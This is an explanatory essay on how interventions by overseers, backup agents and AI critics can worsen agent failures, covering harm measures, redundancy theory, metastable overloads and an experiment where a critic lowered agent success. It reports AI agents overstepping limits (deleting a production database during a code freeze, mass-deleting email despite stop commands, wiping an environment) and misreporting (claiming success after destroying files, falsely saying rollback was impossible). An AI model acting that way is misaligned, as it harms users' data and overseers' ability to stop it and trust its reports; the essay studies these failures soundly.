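# When rescuing a failing AI agent makes the failure worse: evidence and design of escalation, handoff and intervention

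## What it means for a rescue to make a failure worse

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on somebody's behalf instead of only answering questions. It may write and run code, move files, deal with customers or keep a company's servers working. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings, reasons about them with some autonomy and acts toward goals a user has set. Definitions vary, and the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares them. Whoever deploys an agent largely sets its degree of autonomy by deciding how much it may do between human checks.

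When an AI agent fails in the middle of a task, another AI system, ordinary automation or a person may step in. This usually helps, but sometimes it does more damage than the original fault would have done. The problem is older than AI. Fire brigades and flight crews have run into it, and courts and accident investigators have had to work out how to tell a harmful rescue from an unlucky one. The harm discussed here is accidental; agents that deliberately evade oversight are a different problem.

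The *primary agent* is the AI system or automation doing the task when the trouble starts. An *overseer* is a person or system that watches the primary agent and may warn, correct or stop it. A *backup agent* is a second system that takes over the task when the primary agent fails. The term *rescuer* covers overseers, backup agents, automatic safeguards and any person who steps in. An *intervention* is an action by a rescuer that changes what would otherwise have happened.

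*Escalation* means passing a problem to a rescuer with more authority or knowledge. *Handoff* means transferring control, along with the information needed to use it. An agent that pages an engineer has escalated, but the handoff is complete only when the engineer has the controls and knows what the agent has already tried. Until then, it matters whether the system is in a *safe state*, meaning that it can be left as it is without causing further harm. A system is not in a safe state if, for example, the agent has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another.

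### A slow query and a restart

In a hypothetical web shop, an AI agent runs the database and, on a busy evening, keeps retrying a slow query. A backup agent detects that the primary agent has made no progress for several minutes and restarts the database server.

Restarting the database makes sense locally, because it kills the query and releases whatever data the query had locked. But it also cuts every other connection and empties the server's memory, so data that used to load from memory must now be read from disk, which is slower. The shop's web servers all reconnect at once, and impatient customers reload. The database is now slower and faces more requests than before, so it stalls, followed by checkout and stock control, which depend on it.

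This is a *cascading failure*, one that spreads because each failing part overloads or misleads the next. It can also become a *self-sustaining overload*, in which retries keep demand above what the database can handle long after the slow query is gone. The backup agent was right that the primary agent was stuck, and the restart cleared the query, but the diagnosis didn't account for the rest of the shop, where the trouble occurred.

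### Stopping, correcting, replacing, repairing

The backup agent could instead have stopped the primary agent and left the server running, and the shop would have lost one unfinished query. Interventions come in four kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

Stopping an agent leaves its task in whatever state it had reached, which is harmful if that state is unsafe. A stop command may also fail. Wang and colleagues describe a director of AI alignment at Meta who watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her email in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to get to her computer to kill the process. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

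Correcting an agent leaves it in control but changes what it does next, for instance by undoing its last step or sending it a warning. The correction can disrupt an agent that was working correctly. Replacing the agent avoids that risk, but the replacement may lack information about what the first agent left half finished.

Repairing damage already done is the kind of rescue that most needs an accurate picture of the system. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which a user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and "moved" the files one by one to a place that did not exist, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and reported success. When the user asked it to undo the move, it searched for the files in the folder that had never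 existed. Vanlightly concludes that he would not want such an agent to attempt a repair, since the error that caused the damage also corrupts the fix.

In his other case, the repair worked. A coding agent from Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. If he had believed the agent, the loss would have been permanent.

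### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

A rescue is harmful if things turn out worse with it than they would have without it. This is an application of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a measure. Let U be a number for how well things turn out. Then, averaging over what might happen:

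harm = average of max(0, U without the action − U with it)

benefit = average of max(0, U with the action − U without it)

The overall gain from acting is the benefit minus the harm, so actions that do very different amounts of harm can produce the same gain. Richens and colleagues show this with two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The harsh drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Suppose each drug is given to 100 people, 50 of whom would have died untreated. The mild drug saves 30 of those 50 and harms nobody, so 80 people live. The harsh drug saves 40 of the 50 but kills 10 people who would have recovered on their own, so 80 people live in that group too.

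A backup agent that raises the number of finished tasks from 50 in 100 to 80 may still have ruined ten that would have succeeded without it. A task that would have failed but succeeds because of the intervention is a *recovery*, and one that would have succeeded but fails because of it is a *disruption*. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) count both by running the same tasks with and without an AI critic that interrupts the agent. Some differences between the runs may not be due to the critic, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time without any intervention. A rescuer that causes some disruptions can still be worth having if its recoveries outweigh them.

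Whether a rescue made a failure worse can depend on what "without the rescue" means, which negligence law has had to define precisely. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court's baseline was a world in which the rescuer had never become involved. Other baselines can give different answers. The Court of Appeal's *Capital & Counties Plc v Hampshire County Council* (1997) concerned a fire in an office complex in Basingstoke. The officer in charge ordered the sprinklers turned off before his crew had found the seat of the fire, and about eighty minutes later the building was a total loss. The trial judge found that most of the building would have survived if the brigade had come and left the sprinklers on, and he put the damage from switching them off at about £16 million. He could not say whether the building would have burned down if the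 brigade had never come. The brigade was still liable, because it had the burden of proving that the fire would have destroyed the building anyway.

A designer needs both comparisons. The web shop can decide whether to have a backup agent by comparing the rescue with no rescue at all, but it needs the comparison with a better rescue to see that it should take away the restart button at peak load.

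The baseline also has to include help that others would have given. In *Tindall*, a driver named Martin Kendall had skidded off the road on black ice and was waving at passing traffic to warn it. Police arrived and put out a "slow" sign, and Kendall left in an ambulance. The police then took the sign away and left, and within half an hour a head-on collision on the same ice killed two people. The widow of one of them argued that the police had made the road more dangerous than if they had never come, because Kendall would have gone on waving. She lost her case, but the UK Supreme Court accepted that keeping another rescuer from helping is one way of making matters worse. A backup agent does the same thing if it silences an alarm that an engineer would otherwise have responded to.

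The simple test can miss harm when something else was about to cause the same failure. Suppose an automatic timer would have restarted the web shop's server one second later if the backup agent had not. The shop would have been no better off without the backup agent, so the test finds no harm, even though the backup agent's restart brought the shop down. Philosophers have proposed rival accounts of harm based on causation to handle such cases. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) sets out several and offers a formal definition that adds a default level of utility to a causal model. The simple test is enough for most rescues, provided one checks whether a second rescuer was about to do the same thing.

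### New harm, late help and no help

Reports of failed rescues often group together cases that this test separates. The Court of Appeal decided the Basingstoke case together with two others, and the three are useful to compare.

In Basingstoke the rescue caused new harm. In West Yorkshire the water came too late. Fire engines reached a burning classroom next to a chapel within five minutes of the call, but four of the seven nearby hydrants did not work and the crews found the others late or not at all. By the time they had enough water, from a mill dam over half a mile away, they could not save the chapel. In London the rescue failed to help. A crew checked some wasteland after an explosion, were satisfied that the fires were out and left without inspecting the premises next door, where a fire broke out that evening. Only the Basingstoke brigade had to pay. In an older case cited in the *Tindall*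 judgment, a public authority took 178 days to repair a sea wall that competent work would have repaired in 14. It owed the flooded landowner nothing, because the land would have stayed under water without its efforts.

The difference between a rescue that causes new harm and one that arrives too late matters to engineers because the remedies are opposite. Backup agents that cause new harm should step in less often or with fewer powers, while those that arrive too late should step in sooner. A company that counts both as "failed interventions" may well choose the wrong remedy.

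Late help can cause new harm when people wait for it. The *Tindall* judgment describes a woman having an asthma attack, whose doctor called an ambulance at 4.25 pm. Call handlers said twice that it was a few minutes away, but it arrived at 5.05, after she had stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. Without those assurances, somebody would have driven her to hospital in time. An escalation message saying "an engineer is on the way" carries the same risk if everything else stops until the engineer arrives.

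The best current catalogue of agent failures, in which Wang and colleagues sorted 695 public incidents into 12 overlapping types, has no category for harmful rescues. Three of its categories cover cases where intervention was too late, impossible or ineffective. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, as when a coding agent deleted a firm's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In 42, an attempted stop, override or handoff did not restore human control, and in another category, also with 42 incidents, nobody could undo or properly remedy the damage. Rescues that caused new harm appear under other categories. For example, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, deleted and recreated the environment it was working in and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues reasonably use this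 case to illustrate overextended authority, but it was also a repair that did far more damage than a bug fix should.

### What the evidence can establish

Theory can identify how a rescue could backfire and the conditions under which it will, but not how often those conditions hold. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects AI agents that respond first to outages to fix many problems, but eventually to meet a fault too complex for them and make it worse by trying to fix it. They will bring in people only afterwards, who may then have to contend with agents that are still attempting repairs. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often this will happen.

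Experiments can measure how often a rescue makes a failure worse, because researchers can run the same task with and without the rescuer. But the tasks are usually simpler and the stakes lower than in real work. Accident investigators reconstruct a single event in great detail, often from recorders, so they give the best account of why a rescuer acted as it did. But the event happened only once, so they have to infer what would have happened without the rescue. Company reports cover real systems under real load, but the company decides what to publish and is often judging its own repairs.

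Collections of incidents also omit most quiet successes, because these seldom get written up. Suppose a backup agent steps in 1,000 times a year. It fixes the fault 950 times without any customer noticing, fails to help 40 times, and makes things worse 10 times. If the company writes reports only on the last 50 cases, anyone reading them will conclude that the backup agent does harm one time in five, when the true rate is one in a hundred.

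*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) started from more than 10,000 reports in the VOID, a public collection of software incidents. A search for terms such as "automation", "retry storm" and "self-healing" cut these to 459, and an initial round of coding left 189. People had to step in to resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation. Faults that automation fixes by itself rarely produce a report, so this figure doesn't measure how often automation fails. Wang and colleagues warn that their own counts have a similar limit, because failures that organisations catch internally rarely reach the public record and severe outcomes may be over-represented in it.

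So collections overstate the share of rescues that do harm, but they may still undercount harmful rescues, because some of those also go unnoticed. If an overseer stops an agent that was about to finish its task correctly, the log will record a prevented failure, and nobody will have reason to review the decision.

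## Theories of why an added safeguard can add risk

A company that fears its AI agent will fail is likely to add a backup agent, and sound theory supports that choice. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of vacuum tubes that often failed. He proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, credits him with seeing that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts.

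Engineers call the use of backups redundancy. Suppose a primary agent fails on 1% of tasks and its backup would also fail on 1%. If the two fail independently, both fail on 1% of 1% of tasks, or one in 10,000. Aviation relies on the same calculation. The US regulator wants each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Nobody can run a test that long, so engineers multiply the failure rates of duplicated parts. Downer notes that critics of these calculations rarely object to the backups themselves.

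A backup has to be connected to the system it protects, and the multiplication leaves out that connection.

### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that a system with two properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that a change in one part quickly changes others, leaving little time to intervene. The web shop has both properties on a busy evening, since checkout, stock control and the web servers all depend on one database and stall within seconds if it does.

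A safeguard adds parts and connections, so it can make a system more complex. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant.

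Backups also need something to determine when to use them. Downer explains that when an airliner loses an engine, an electronic supervisor detects the failure, cuts the fuel, adjusts the rudder and makes up for the missing thrust. The supervisor can fail too. Giving it a backup would require another supervisor to select between the two, so designers eventually have to accept a component with no backup. In the web shop, that component is whatever detects that the primary agent is stuck.

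Companies often add safeguards after an accident. The physician Richard Cook warns in *How Complex Systems Fail* that these additions increase the number of hidden faults and make the next accident harder to detect and block.

Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind where an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues accept much of his argument about redundancy but think his conclusion is too pessimistic, because he considers no remedy except redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control loosens the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart, so a controller usually has time to correct a mistake. Designers can also limit the damage from accidents they did not foresee, as shipbuilders do by fitting lifeboats.

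Perrow's theory is also hard to test because he gave no numerical measure of complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system too complex after it has failed.

### Shared causes

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied this kind of reasoning to guards at American nuclear sites. Many experts wanted more guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding them could make the sites less secure. He described three ways a backup can backfire: shared causes of failure, people relying on one another to act, and people operating the system less cautiously.

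The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical guidance computers. On its maiden flight in 1996, the software produced a number too large for the computers to handle, both shut down within a fraction of a second, and the rocket broke up. Downer also describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying into volcanic ash. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash. Maintenance errors can also make redundant parts fail together. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly fitted oil plugs.

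These are *common-cause failures*, in which one cause defeats two or more safeguards. Even a small share of them can make it much more likely that the safeguards fail together. Suppose again that each agent fails on 1% of tasks, but that 10% of those failures have a cause that stops both agents. Both agents then fail from a shared cause on 0.1% of tasks. Each agent also fails separately on 0.9% of tasks, and these separate failures fall on the same task 0.9% of 0.9% of the time, or about 0.008%.

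chance that both fail = 0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.11%

This is about eleven times the figure for independent agents. Adding a third agent with the same weakness would only lower it to 0.10%, while reducing the shared portion from 10% of failures to 1% would lower it to 0.02% with just two agents. A company is better off making its backup agent different from the primary agent than buying another copy. Using a different language model may not be enough, because researchers have measured a large overlap between the errors of different models.

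Still, 0.11% is nine times better than the 1% for an agent working alone. A shared cause of failure makes a backup less useful than it looked, but the backup is worse than nothing only if it causes failures of its own. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine can keep the aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and bring the aircraft down.

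Suppose that each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of a fatal fire (both figures are invented), and that the aircraft can fly on one engine.

| Engines | Chance that all stop | Chance of a fatal fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 4 | almost none | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second engine removes nearly all the risk, the third makes no difference and the fourth makes things worse.

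A backup agent can do harm in the same way by taking over tasks that were going well. The primary agent fails 100 of 10,000 tasks, and a backup agent with the 10% shared weakness recovers about 89 of those 100. But if the backup also ruins 1% of the 9,900 healthy tasks, it ruins 99, and the company would have done better without it. Because healthy tasks far outnumber failing ones, even a low rate of mistaken takeovers can cancel the benefit.

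### Relying on one another, and riskier operation

Sagan's second mechanism is that people may check less carefully when they know others are also checking. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design writer Don Norman (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that they missed the error partly because there were so many of them, but nobody knows whether a smaller group would have found it.

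Sagan illustrated the effect with a simple model. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, protection rises from 75% with one guard to 84% with two, then falls, reaching zero with six.

Protection collapses in the model if each added guard subtracts a fixed 15% from the others' effectiveness. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) also tests a version that multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every addition. Protection then climbs to about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. If each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, protection rises to nearly 100% and stays there over any realistic number of guards. Bunn finds the multiplying versions more plausible because many sites use large guard forces and evidently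 don't find them useless.

Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stand and fight in a larger force. A larger force can also post two people wherever one person alone could cause a catastrophe. No public data existed on the strength of these effects, so Bunn proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that the sites already held. He read Sagan's article as a warning, and it did not show that guard forces should stay small.

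The third mechanism is that people take more risks when they feel protected. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings to seal each joint in its boosters. Dulac and colleagues write that the second ring helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather even if the first ring failed. The first ring's failure led the second to fail too. A company with a backup agent might similarly let its primary agent handle larger payments or work longer without human checks. Total losses could then rise even if the backup agent worked as intended.

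Ghaffarzadegan put all three mechanisms into a computer simulation in which managers keep hiring guards until security reaches the level they want. Of the three, only shared causes were enough on their own to make the policy backfire. The shared cause in the simulation is infiltration by attackers, which is not accidental harm. But infiltration grows because managers hire more guards than they can supervise, and that can happen with honest rescuers too. The problem went away when managers expanded supervision along with the guard force.

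In the simulation, people's reliance on one another mostly wasted effort, though it also made the shared-cause problem worse. The simulation's assumptions allow total protection to fall temporarily as guards are added. With 1.2 times the normal number of guards, each is 70% as effective, so the force has 84% of its original strength. With twice the number, it has 110%. A manager who added only a few guards would therefore be worse off. Riskier operation didn't make the policy fail by itself, but it kept reducing the safety margin. These results come from assumed curves, so they show which mechanisms can cause harm, but not how much harm they cause in practice.

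Norman adds that if a safety measure gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers will defeat it, for instance by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. Engineers may likewise switch off an overseer that interrupts too often.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

The web shop's failed restart was close to what Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, call a metastable failure, a self-sustaining overload. It involved no shared cause or careless checking. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and hospital planners have long known about similar problems.

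Suppose the shop's database can answer 300 requests a second and customers send 250. When a web server gets no answer within a few seconds, it gives up and tries again, at most twice. The overload then develops in four steps:

1. The backup agent restarts the database, which answers nothing for a minute.
2. The waiting requests time out and the web servers send them again, so up to 750 requests arrive each second.
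3. The database comes back and works at full speed, but a long queue has formed. By the time it answers a request, the web server that sent it has given up.
4. Since almost every request times out, the web servers send almost every request three times. This keeps the load at 750, and the queue never clears.

The database is now fully busy producing answers that nobody is waiting for. The restart is over and the slow query is gone, so an engineer who looks for a broken part won't find one.

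Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, work out when a system is safe from this. In its simplest form the rule is:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ (largest growth in work × largest loss of capacity)

Retries can triple the work here, so the safe load is 300 ÷ 3 = 100 requests a second. Below that level, the database can catch up even if the web servers send every request three times. No load is safe if retries are unlimited. If the restart also empties the database's memory and halves its speed, the safe load drops to 50 requests a second.

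At 250 requests a second the shop runs well but is vulnerable. Companies accept this because the alternative is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second and sits behind a cache, a fast store of recent answers. When the cache answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times what it can handle, and requests time out, which can stop the cache from refilling. Aleksey Charapko, who worked on the study, argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that running in the vulnerable state is acceptable if engineers manage the risk. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) presents models that predict when a service is vulnerable.

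The mathematics is also a reason to step in early, because removing the trigger can be enough while retries are still building up. In the web shop, normal capacity is 1.2 times normal load, so the system will recover if the trouble ends before retries have raised the load by 20%, but it may not if the trouble lasts longer. Once the overload sustains itself, engineers have to turn customers away, limit retries or add capacity. Turning off retries would bring the shop's load back to 250, and the queue would slowly clear.

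Restarting can also be the right move, because it empties the queue. Twitter engineers ran a peak-load test, which is meant to expose weaknesses before they cause an outage. The test took place on a busy day and pushed a core service into a self-sustaining overload. Reducing the load stopped the decline, but performance stayed below target until the service restarted. A restart helps if the benefit of clearing the queue outweighs the harm from lost memory and the rush of reconnections.

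Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for such failures and found 21, to which they added the one at Twitter. They also found that at least 4 of 15 major outages over about a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, were of this kind. The pattern therefore seems to be rare among reported incidents but fairly common among the worst ones. However, the AWS count is small, and the reports often gave so little detail that the researchers had to use their judgement and marked some cases as only plausible.

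Retries kept the overload going in 11 of the 21 public cases. A retry is a small automatic rescue that is harmless when one request fails by chance, but it makes things worse when thousands fail together because the system is overloaded. In another case, engineers restarted the servers of a Cassandra database one after another for maintenance. Each restarted server had to catch up on the data it had missed, which added work for the servers already handling its requests.

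### Two controllers, one process

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explains accidents as failures of control. In her theory, a thermostat, an AI agent and an engineer are all controllers. Each has a goal, a way to act on some process, a way to observe it, and a model of the process's current state and how it will respond. A controller chooses its actions based on its model, so if the model is wrong, it may choose an action that would have been right had the model been accurate.

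A system can fail even when all its parts work correctly. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal. The software engineers had been told that this signal would mean the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines too early. Dulac and colleagues point out that the legs and the software both performed correctly. A backup computer running the same software would also have shut down the engines too early.

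Leveson also discusses a chemical reactor whose computer was programmed to respond to any fault by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm. A catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a warning that a gearbox was low on oil. It held the flow at its low rate, and the reactor overheated. The designers had assumed that freezing the controls would always leave the plant in a safe state.

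Adding a rescuer gives a process a second controller, with its own model of that process. Suppose the primary agent is moving £500 between two accounts and stalls after taking the money out of the first. The backup agent detects that the second account is short and pays in £500. The primary agent then resumes its unfinished task and, with no information about the backup's payment, pays in £500 as well. Both agents acted correctly on the information they had, but the second account now has £500 too much. If each agent instead assumes that the other will finish the transfer, the second account never receives the money.

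Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* treats coordination among controllers as a separate topic in accident analysis. Accidents are most likely where two controllers' responsibilities overlap, so that both act, or where they meet, so that each may leave a task to the other. The AWS outage of October 2025 began with such a conflict between redundant copies of one automated system. To avoid these conflicts, controllers have to share an accurate picture of the process and know what the others are doing, which making each copy more reliable does not achieve.

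Limiting what a rescuer may do is another way to avoid conflicts. Dulac and colleagues observe that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing but cannot order one. This works because carrier operations allow several ways to delay or divert an aircraft. An AI overseer that may only pause an agent is in a similar position, provided the task can safely wait.

Leveson's theory helps a designer find dangerous combinations of actions before an accident, but it does not supply probabilities. After an accident, almost anything can count as inadequate control, so fitting a past case is weak evidence for the theory.

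### Hochstein's conjecture

The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2017) suggests in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to deal with a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose was to improve reliability. His 2026 forecast about AI agents and outages follows the same reasoning.

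He gave three AWS outages as examples. In 2017 an engineer investigating a slow billing system intervened and brought down a storage service. In 2015 healthy storage servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure that AWS had presumably designed to tolerate faults. The 2012 outage involved a memory leak in software that monitored the health of servers. An independent analysis by Huang and colleagues supports the 2015 example, classing that outage as a self-sustaining overload.

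Three outages at one company, chosen by someone who had already noticed the pattern, cannot show that "most" major incidents fit it. The conjecture also has no threshold for how reliable a system must be before it applies, so anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying the system wasn't reliable enough. In *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein widens the category by adding an outage caused by a bot-detection system, which protects customers from unwanted traffic. That is not quite the same as improving reliability.

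The conjecture could be true even if safeguards reduce risk. Suppose a service without safeguards would have 100 major outages in ten years, all from simple faults such as a dead disk. The company adds safeguards that prevent 98 of these outages but cause three new ones, which leaves five. Anyone who reads the five outage reports will find that safeguards caused 60% of the outages, even though safeguards cut the total by 95%.

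*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, a post on the computer science blog Metadata, says in discussing overloads that companies have already hardened their systems against the obvious failures, so the remaining ones are hard to detect. Cook similarly holds that safety measures and alert staff block most accidents before they develop.

The word "involve" also makes the conjecture easier to satisfy. In a heavily protected system, a fault has to get past several safeguards before it can cause a major outage, so nearly every major outage will involve a safeguard in some way. InfoQ's summary of a later interview with Hochstein makes a stronger claim, that large failures generally happen *because of* a mitigation or a reliability subsystem. Supporting that claim would require showing, for each outage, that it would have been smaller or would not have happened without the safeguard.

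The conjecture is more useful for deciding where to look for the cause of a reliable company's next major outage. Its retry rules, health checks and emergency procedures are good places to start. Deciding whether to remove one of these safeguards also requires knowing how many outages it has prevented.

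## Experiments in which an AI critic interrupts a working agent

Vasudev and colleagues measured the recoveries and disruptions caused by an overseer that interrupted AI agents whenever it predicted they would fail. The overseer had scored well in testing, but the agents usually completed fewer tasks with it than without.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

The overseer, or *critic*, was a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers trained it on 7,636 steps from past runs, labelling each step by whether its run succeeded or failed. At each step of a new run, the critic estimated the probability that the run would fail, and it normally intervened when the estimate exceeded 60%.

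The researchers measured the critic's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random step from the failed runs a higher risk than a random step from the successful runs. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect critic scores 1. This critic scored 0.94 on tasks that were not in its training data.

The critic had two ways to intervene. A *rollback* undid the agent's last action and let it try again. A *warning* left the action in place and added a message saying that the critic predicted failure and the agent should reconsider. The researchers tested each method with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates adjusted to match real failure rates more closely, which made four versions. The critic could intervene up to three times in a run, and the agent could take up to 15 actions.

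Three agents worked on questions that require several facts (HotPotQA), research tasks that need the web and other tools (GAIA), and household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld). The table gives each agent's success rate without the critic, followed by the range of its success rates across the four versions of the critic.

| Agent | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
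|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

No version of the critic raised success on HotPotQA or GAIA. Even with the least harmful version, MiniMax's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA, drops far too large to be chance. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more there, so the researchers treat this gain as a sign of direction, not a precise estimate.

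### Why working runs failed

In every run that the critic ruined, the agent alone would have succeeded within its first step or two. On a HotPotQA question about which star of "Roseanne" appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, so the agent started searching, and the search triggered another intervention. The agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. This happened often to MiniMax, whose share of HotPotQA runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

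Interruptions helped when the agent's first answer was a bad guess. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen working without the critic chose Carter. After three interventions, it did more research and correctly chose Seals.

The critic also raised far more false alarms than its AUROC of 0.94 might suggest. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, Qwen alone would have failed 42 questions, but the critic intervened at least three times on 78, so at least 36 of those were questions Qwen would have answered correctly. AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks steps by risk, and a critic with a high score can still place many steps that need no intervention above its alarm threshold. The 0.94 also came from a test on only 21 tasks.

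Vasudev and colleagues therefore checked whether a better critic would have prevented the losses, mostly using Qwen on HotPotQA:

- **Threshold:** They tried six thresholds from 40% to 90%. The best gave 54% success, still below the 57% that Qwen achieved alone.
- **Size:** A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better, probably because the training data covered too few kinds of task.
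- **Wording:** Warnings written for the specific situation raised Qwen's success from 49.7% to 54.0%, compared with the standard warning, but cut MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.
- **Timing:** Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49% success, against 51% with the critic. Allowing interruptions only after the fifth step gave 53%.

Waiting is not always better, though. On ALFWorld, late warnings left Qwen's success unchanged at 5.8%, and late rollbacks lowered it to 4.3%.

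The researchers also calculated what a perfect critic could achieve on HotPotQA by counting only interventions in runs that would otherwise have failed. Rollbacks would have added 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. The gains are small because most failing runs still failed after the rollback. Running every task twice and keeping the better result would have added 6.7 to 11 points, but this requires a perfect judge, and some tasks, such as paying a bill, are not safe to run twice.

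This ceiling applies to simple rollbacks, and a more informative correction might recover more runs. *RIPPLE* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents that varied only the critique, keeping the agent, the code and all earlier steps the same. A critique that diagnosed the fault and suggested a direction raised recoveries by 23.1 points. A critique of similar length and style that left out the specific cause raised them by only 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered them by 14.2. Like the critique that left out the cause, the standard warning in the HotPotQA experiments did not name one.

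### The break-even failure rate

Whether a critic helps depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails when working alone. Let *r* be the share of those failures that the intervention recovers, and *d* the share of the agent's successes that it disrupts. The intervention adds *p·r* to the success rate and takes away *(1 − p)·d*:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

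The two effects cancel when p·r = (1 − p)·d, which gives:

break-even failure rate = d ÷ (r + d)

An intervention raises the success rate only if it recovers more failing runs than it disrupts successful ones. If it recovers 20% of failures and disrupts 20% of successes, for example, the agent has to fail more than half its tasks for the intervention to help.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these quantities in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on. In their own pilot, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks and failed 89% of the time. The intervention recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes:

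break-even = 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

change = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points

The critic ruined more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but there were so few of these that its net effect was still positive. The measured gain in the pilot was 4.7 points. This does not confirm the prediction, because the predicted and measured gains come from the same runs and differ only through rounding.

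The full set of 202 tasks was a better test. Rollbacks gained up to 2.1 points and warnings up to 2.8, so the effect was in the direction the pilot predicted but much smaller. Qwen failed 94% of the full set, and at that failure rate the pilot's values of *r* and *d* predict a gain of 8 points. The additional failures were probably harder to recover from.

The 50-task pilot is enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's but not to establish a small gain. Its percentages correspond to about 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions, and 25 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

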